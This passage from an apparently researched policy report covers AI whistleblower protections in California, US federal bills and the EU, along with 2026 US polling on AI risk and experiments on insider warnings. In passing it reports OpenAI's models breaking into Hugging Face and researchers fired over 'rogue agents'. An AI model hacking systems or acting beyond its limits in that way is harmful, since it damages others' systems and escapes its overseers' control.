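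Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. A sincere but poorly supported report could therefore leave her unprotected if the company works out who she is, which may be easy in a small safety team.

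If the company fires an employee who spoke out and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing. These rules help the employee, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions.

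SB 53 would therefore protect the researcher for telling the attorney general that the model is unsafe. It is less clear what the attorney general could do, because LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The researcher might have more success by checking whether her company has broken its own commitments. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about such risks. If her company's framework ruled out releasing a model with this ability, the release could violate SB 53. Any employee, covered or not, could report that.

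### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsor the House version.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors, with no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a supervisor or any member of Congress, so the researcher could safely write to her senator.

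The words "appropriately respond" worry some of the bill's supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by two nonprofits that want stronger protections, argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. They may overstate the burden, since the bill protects her report if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger. But if her managers had held three meetings about her findings, the company could still argue that it had responded appropriately.

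The bill would give a successful claimant her job back, twice the back pay owed to her, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Whether the money would be enough depends on how courts treat equity, which is legally unsettled. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, doubling it would give her roughly what she would have earned in cash and equity over the same period.

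The bill would also not cover people who test models for an outside organisation, if they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies, suggests that such gaps matter. According to two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to close that gap.

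In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Senate.

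On 27 April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced a second bill that supports whistleblowers, H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026) describes it as a wide-ranging package that includes protection for people who report AI safety risks or violations. The House referred it to seven committees. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) showed no further progress by September, so this bill, like the first, does not currently protect the researcher.

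### Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that the directive's protection against retaliation covers breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. For the tool's first eight months, people could report breaches of the Act in confidence but could not rely on the directive if their employer found out and retaliated.

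The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. They can send documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

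The AI Office asks for reports of breaches, so the researcher must again point to a broken rule, but she is more likely to find one here. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model that helps amateurs make weapons could breach that duty, even though no provision specifically bans the release. If she works in Paris and reasonably believes this has happened, the directive protects her when she reports it to the AI Office. If she works in San Francisco, she could probably report it there too, but whether her employer could fire her would still depend on American law.

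### Posting the same belief online

SB 53 doesn't protect a researcher who posts on social media that a model is unsafe, even if the danger is imminent. Grassley's bill wouldn't either. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting employees who go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

European law protects an employee who publicly discloses a breach if she has already reported it to the authorities and they have not acted properly, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. It also protects her if reporting to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. Coxon's statement that AI developers believe their work could kill everyone would probably not have qualified, because it did not identify a breach.

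An employee's contractual risk also depends on what she writes. "I think this model is dangerous" reveals no secret, so the main contractual threat is a non-disparagement clause. If she adds her test results, she probably breaks her confidentiality agreement as well. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who posted their fears while working at Anthropic, were relying mostly on their employer's tolerance.

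The law therefore gives the least protection to warnings that reach voters. A report to the attorney general may lead to an investigation, but it creates no public pressure if the public never hears about it.

### Do employees use the official channels?

Regulators clearly want reports, but there is much less evidence that workers are sending them. On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon's posts, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of dangerous or possibly illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no count of reports. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, which should provide the first useful figures.

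One known attempt to use a formal channel failed. Andreas Kirsch, one of the two researchers who revealed the Google DeepMind clause, said he had challenged it in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed. He published the clause on X in October, and Google changed its position within two weeks. OpenAI had also changed its exit agreements only after press coverage. These two cases are weak evidence that publicity works better than formal channels, because problems solved quietly don't make the news. A survey asking employees whether they know about the channels and trust them would be better evidence.

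Claims of retaliation are also hard to assess from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies this. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover harm to children from an ordinary product, so to be protected she would need to have reported a violation of some law. Protection for the researchers whom OpenAI reportedly fired over information about rogue agents would depend largely on whom they had told.

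### The case against wider protection

A safety complaint can contain a company's legitimate secrets. Test results may reveal how a company trains its models or how an attacker could misuse them. Some legislators already see insiders as a security risk. On 29 September 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

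Supporters of wider protection reply that telling an official is very different from telling a competitor or a foreign government. One supporter, quoted in a statement from the Office of Sen. Coons (2025), calls Grassley's bill a "vital safety valve" that would bring security concerns to regulators early. Federal trade secret law already lets people give secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Like ordinary whistleblower law, it leaves out dangers that don't appear to break any law. Gitau and colleagues would protect some public disclosures, under conditions similar to Europe's, but never disclosures of classified information.

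Employees could also abuse the protection. Someone who expects to lose their job could file a safety report first and call the dismissal retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, which would make this more tempting. The employer could rebut the presumption, though, and should be able to if it has good records of the employee's poor performance.

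Deciding when a forecast is reasonable is harder. Experts disagree so widely about catastrophic risk that a court might struggle to call any safety researcher's fear unreasonable, and a pessimist could claim protection for objecting to every release. This does little harm if the objection goes to an official who can examine it and dismiss it. A mistaken public alarm can seriously damage a company before anyone checks it, so it makes sense to hold an employee who goes public to a higher standard than one who writes to the attorney general.

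## How worried is the public, and about what?

Americans were uneasy about AI long before the insider warnings of September 2026. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, drawn from a panel that NORC at the University of Chicago recruits at random. In the poll, 64% called AI development too fast and only 8% called it too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

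The second figure is less striking than it looks because people can rate every goal as very important without giving anything up. Nearly as many gave protecting workers the same rating. The lower ratings for other goals are more informative. Only about half called promoting innovation very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. "Human control" can also mean different things. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on matters like hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Someone who wants a person to check loan decisions and someone who fears rogue superintelligence would both tell AP-NORC that human control is very important.

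In the Voter Poll in November, 57% of voters said that AI would mostly hurt society and 24% that it would mostly help. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 57% also said AI was bad for society, but 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The public seems much less worried in Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, in which 39% think AI does more harm than good, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

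Most of this disagreement probably comes from the answer choices. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Almost everyone in the ABC poll picked a side. A large share of Americans seem to have mixed feelings that lean negative when pollsters press them to choose. Only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good than harm.

### Has worry grown?

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, provides the longest useful series of answers to one unchanged question. Respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out. It has hardly changed since then, at 51% in 2024, 50% in June 2025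 and 52% in June 2026.

Answers to Gallup's question changed more than answers to Pew's. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That looks more like a return to the earlier level than a new wave of alarm. Both series can be right, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could decide a year later that AI does more harm than good, which would change their answer to Gallup but not to Pew.

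Fear for jobs has risen in both Pew's and Gallup's polling. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. The share of registered voters who were extremely or very worried about AI also rose, to 63% in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

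It's harder to say whether more people now think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three speeds. Some of Pew's unsure respondents would have said "too quickly" if they had had to choose, so the share who think this could even have fallen slightly. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. When it asked a similar question three weeks later, 71% of Democrats agreed but fewer Republicans and independents did, so the overall figure must have been below 71%, though opinion probably didn't change that much in three weeks.

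The wish for a slower pace dates back to at least 2023. In a YouGov poll that July for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up (Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023)).

### What people fear

The ABC poll gives the best recent ranking of fears because respondents answered the same question about several risks. The table shows the percentage who saw a "high risk" of each as AI grows.

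| Risk | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| More economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

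Hacking is the public's top fear, which is not surprising three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It is also the fear that overlaps most with the insiders' warnings. But people don't necessarily imagine AI acting alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and an even larger share worried that people would use models to harm others.

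The ABC list leaves out misinformation and children. Concern about misinformation is at least as widespread as concern about hacking. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from around the start of March 2026, 80% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in news and social media. In December 2025, Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters whether AI would expose young people to harmful content online, and 63% agreed. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published the result in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). About as many people worry about privacy. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April 2026, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. The questions and groups surveyed differed between polls, so these worries can't be ranked precisely, but a clear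 majority shared each one.

Loss of control divides people more evenly. In the March Fox poll, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally welcomes new technology, reports in *Americans want to feel in control of AI* that more voters chose economic disruption than AI falling out of human control when they had to say which worried them more.

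Poll results on extinction from AI depend heavily on the question. In 2023 three in four voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI could "eventually" pose a threat to humanity's existence, but a person can agree with that without thinking extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. The research firm Public First, polling 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, asked about the risk on a scale. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline that more than half of Americans think AI could wipe out humanity combines all three groups, although only the first thinks it probably will.

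It would be wrong to read the step from Jain's 27% in early summer to ABC's 33% in October as growing fear, because a "high risk" need not mean "likely". Even the lowest of these figures is remarkable, since about one adult in six said the end of humanity was almost certain. But few people behave as though they believed that, and some may have used the answer to express general dislike of AI. (Few voters rank AI among their top issues, either.)

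### Who worries most

Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on most measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and in the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said it was bad for society. Earlier in 2026 the difference was smaller or reversed. At the start of June, YouGov found a gap of only 5 points between the parties on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In the March Fox poll, Republicans were more worried than the average voter about AI taking control of humans (58% against 52%), and "very conservative" voters were among the most worried groups, at 63%.

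One explanation is that Republicans followed Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax by October. The timing fits, but these polls can't confirm it, because no two used the same wording and fear of AI taking control isn't quite the same as fear of extinction.

Adults under 30 use AI much more than older people, but they are also among its harshest critics. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports AP-NORC's finding that 70% of people under 30 hold this view, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Concern about jobs may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because three-quarters of under-30s now expect AI to reduce employment, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59.

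The age gap doesn't look the same in every poll. In YouGov's June survey, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to say the pace was about right (28% against 18%). In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 39% of millennials and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned about AI. The gap seems to come mostly from people in their twenties, so a poll that groups them with people in their thirties and early forties can easily miss it.

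Men like AI more than women do. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 49% of respondents viewed AI favourably, compared with 57% of men and 63% of men under 55. Fox News found in December 2025 that women were more likely than men to want a slower pace, and that worry among women had risen by 9 points in two years.

Regular users of AI are more optimistic about it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. Young adults use it a lot and are growing more hostile to it, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't win people over. Many people evidently find AI useful but still dislike where it is heading. In the ABC poll, half of adults said it was good for them personally, even though most called it bad for society.

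CBS News found that views of AI were only loosely related to age and party, and more closely related to whether someone expected AI to take jobs. People who expected this were also more pessimistic about AI's other effects, so economic worry and fear of AI in general may be hard to separate, even in the same person.

### Which rules people support

Two-thirds of adults in the ABC poll, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Only 22% thought it was doing about the right amount. Polls that word the question differently also find majorities for regulation in both parties. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, and that party made no significant difference after adjusting for factors such as age, income and ideology.

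Support for particular rules is often higher still. In the March Fox poll, 89% wanted clear labels on images, videos and text made with AI. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,228 people in January 2025 for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 68% wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies and 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. It also reports that 73% backed safety requirements combined with government approval before release, which is close to licensing. Because the question combined the two, we can't tell how many people would accept licensing by itself.

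Voters also tend to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* reports that 59% of voters opposed a provision in a congressional budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for children's safety online. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a consumer group that wants more regulation, cites a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies. In that poll, 57% opposed adding preemption to a defence bill, 19% supported it, and about a quarter gave neither answer.

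People agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News found in December 2025 that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May 2026, 51% of voters favored coordinating with other countries and 49% favored acting independently, with a sharp divide between the parties (Fox News (2026)). People also have little faith that government will do the job well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found such doubts in every age group.

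### Do Americans want a pause?

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced on 3 September 2026. The bill would combine Sanders's ban on superintelligence with a halt to advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reports that 68% of those polled supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

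Common Dreams doesn't give the poll's exact wording, but by its description, the poll combined the pause and the ban on superintelligence into one proposal. Voters who wanted the ban but disliked the pause could give only one answer to both, so the 68% can't measure support for either on its own.

It also matters whether a poll presents the case against regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes the opponents' argument that premature rules would sacrifice economic benefits and give up strategic ground to China. Voters would certainly hear this argument in a real campaign. A poll that leaves it out shows how people react to the supporters' pitch, which is useful to know but doesn't forecast how they would vote in a referendum.

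Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, especially when they have no strong view. This hardly affects answers about jobs, which most people have thought about. When Morning Consult asked voters to agree or disagree that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, 69% agreed, and when Pew offered a choice between more jobs, fewer jobs and not much difference, 71% chose fewer. But few people can have thought about the Sanders-Casar bill, which was less than a week old when Data for Progress published its results. Only about 7% took no side, which suggests that many people formed their opinion during the interview.

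One remedy is to inform people before asking them. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) first describes the benefits of AI and then the dangers, such as criminals using it to take down energy grids. The answers show what people might think after some reflection, but they don't represent a public that hasn't been briefed.

Sponsors can also influence answers with a single phrase. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that two-thirds of 2,000 adults surveyed for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if it is developed without proper safeguards". The sample was a respectable size, but the condition made it easy to agree, since people would expect almost anything to be dangerous without proper safeguards. Public Citizen's memo cites another question in which the careful option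 included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of each party chose that option, though its wording could have been expected to attract even more support.

Still, a poll's sponsor doesn't always get the result it would like. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, launched an organisation in September 2026 and commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that about half said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC, which had no stake in the answer, found a much higher share later that month.

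Public First's poll for Politico is the best check on the 68%, because it gave people a reason for each side. According to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already advanced enough, and having companies keep building more powerful models, because of the great benefits to humanity. With this wording, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. The interviews took place just after Coxon's and Amodei's warnings, which would if anything have raised support for a pause.

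Part of the difference could be that Data for Progress polled likely voters and Public First polled all adults. But among people who voted in 2024, Public First found 44% support on the right and 58% on the left, so support was well below 68% even among voters. Nearly half of Trump's voters also said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

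Mentioning AI's benefits or China reduces support for slower development much less when the alternative to speed is "care" rather than a pause. In May 2025 the Axios Harris poll asked people whether AI should be developed slowly to get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs, or quickly, even if that meant mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% chose slow and 23% fast. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% preferred a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Almost everyone can support care because, unlike a pause, it doesn't specify what anyone would have to stop doing.

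Views on a complete ban depend even more on the other options offered. In Transformer's poll, 48% preferred banning more powerful AI to having no regulation, and only 18% preferred no regulation. When CBS News let people choose to slow development down, very few wanted to stop it completely. Most of the CBS respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

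A legislator can therefore be confident that most constituents, probably including most Republicans, support stronger federal oversight. Between half and two-thirds of the public supports a pause, but that support could fall considerably once opponents bring up China.

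## Do insider warnings change what people think?

People who read about extinction from AI rate the technology as somewhat more dangerous, at least for a few minutes afterwards. Nobody knows whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from an insider, because no published experiment appears to have compared AI company employees or whistleblowers with other messengers. Polls from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon and several colleagues spoke out, show no clear jump in public concern.

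Experiments are the best evidence because researchers decide at random who sees a warning. People who read Coxon's posts were probably already more worried about AI than people who ignored them, so a survey comparing the two groups wouldn't show how much of the difference the posts caused.

### What happens when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all but 1,500 of them American. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times, so the prose was similar across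 groups.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 participants moving up one point while the rest stay the same. That is a modest effect for five alarming headlines in a row. On a 10-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

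A longer argument may do more, especially for people new to the subject. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a moderator then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. It rose by 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

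This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was measuring the effect of his own speech. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been the least impressed.

Neither study questioned its participants again later. This is a serious gap, because an effect that fades within a week would matter little to a politician.

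### Does worry become support for rules?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, including a control group. They randomly gave the others one of three forecasts of when AI would cause large job losses: 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together raised concern about unemployment but did not change people's views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining.

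Nearer dates did not generally make people more worried. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* suggests this forecast may have seemed more credible. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, insiders who warn about the next year or two may persuade fewer people.

*Managing the artificial intelligence revolution* also found that information about AI made Danish firms somewhat more concerned but did not significantly change the policies they preferred.

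Both experiments were about AI and work, so their results may not apply to rules for frontier models. Warnings probably wouldn't change opinion on those rules much anyway, because most people already support them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A warning can't raise that figure much, although it might make people care more about the issue.

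Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Because people were comparing messages, one about extinction could persuade many of them and still rank low. Jobs also had a drawback as a subject, because people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

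### Does it matter who gives the warning?

To measure how much the messenger matters, researchers would have to show everyone the same warning and change only the name attached to it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) did this for policy proposals on subjects such as geoengineering. Participants read identical text and were told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. Attributing the text to AI did not make it less persuasive. That suggests content matters more than authorship, but neither supposed author had inside knowledge or anything to lose by speaking, which are the main reasons to listen to an insider.

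*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on warnings about AI itself. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk from one of six sources. These included scientists, governments and AI companies, but not an individual employee. The posts covered two kinds of risk, so only about 53 people saw each of the 12 versions, and the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

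In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* tested quotations from prominent people but removed their names to avoid biasing the answers. This is a sensible way to compare messages, but it cannot measure any effect of who said them.

The most relevant evidence on executives' warnings comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes how conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many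 were horrified, and they no longer saw catastrophic risk as mere conjecture.

A real incident may therefore persuade people who distrust the experts. But Engagious had no control group, and it also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either the incident or those other changes could have helped.

Most Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies, with 74% reporting little or no trust in them in the September Quinnipiac poll. A former employee who gave up equity to speak might be trusted more, or might be trusted less because he is not well known.

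A fairly cheap experiment could settle this. Researchers could show people the same warning, attributed at random to a former employee, an executive, an academic, a politician or nobody, and question them again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions, they would need about 1,600 people per version, or 8,000 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

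Agreement among experts may influence people more than any one speaker does. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Campaigners could not honestly use this method to warn about extinction, because experts disagree about that risk.

### Did opinion change in September 2026?

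Coxon resigned on 8 September, so polls that asked the same question before and after that date provide a rough natural test. The closest pair comes from Reuters/Ipsos.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, to 20 September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in your daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
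| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | roughly 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |

Small changes like these could easily be due to chance. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in August and a different 1,000 in September, and about half of each group say yes. Each result has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Both polls contribute error to the difference between them, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. To reduce that to 2 points, the pollster would need to interview about 4,800 people each time.

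Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters use complex sampling methods and weight the answers to match the population. This loss of precision is called a design effect. AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults would have had a margin of error of 2.1 points if it had used a simple random sample, but Labow reports 2.9. If two polls of 1,000 people each lost precision at the same rate, a change of less than about 6 points between them would be within the margin of error.

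The 3-point rise in the first row of the table is inconclusive. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between the two polls would be about 4.2 points.

The Quinnipiac result is more informative because it makes a large rise unlikely. Its March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If the September poll's margin was similar, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. However, the question was about AI's effect on daily life, and someone could come to fear superintelligence without changing their answer.

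The third question is closest to what the insiders said, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports almost no change in the answers over fourteen months. The same two polls did detect a rise in opposition to letting AI choose military targets, from 49% to 57%, according to World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險*. There is no particular reason to think that fear of losing control fell during 2025 and recovered after the warnings, though it is possible.

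Opinion had shifted more clearly months before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. In April 2025, 44% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). By the following March, that share had risen 11 points, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

Comparing polls from different pollsters can't reliably fill the gaps. The share of people who think AI is moving too fast was about 14 points higher in AP-NORC's September poll than in a poll for Alex Bores, reported by Gold, from earlier that month. Much of that difference could come from wording and sampling rather than a change in opinion.

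Getting people's attention is different from changing their opinions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the story evidently reached many people. Past warnings often had not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the well-known expert statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

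Even a large jump in public concern in September would have been hard to attribute to Coxon. The full extent of the Hugging Face incident had emerged only weeks before. Senator Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th, and Trump pushed back. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that data centers had also become prominent in major races as the midterms approached. Researchers could partly isolate the campaign's effect by comparing states with many advertisements about AI to states with few, but they couldn't do the same for national news, which reached every state at once. Coxon's posts may also have prompted some of what followed. If they helped persuade Amodei to publish his essay, part of its effect on the public was an indirect effect of the posts.

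### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

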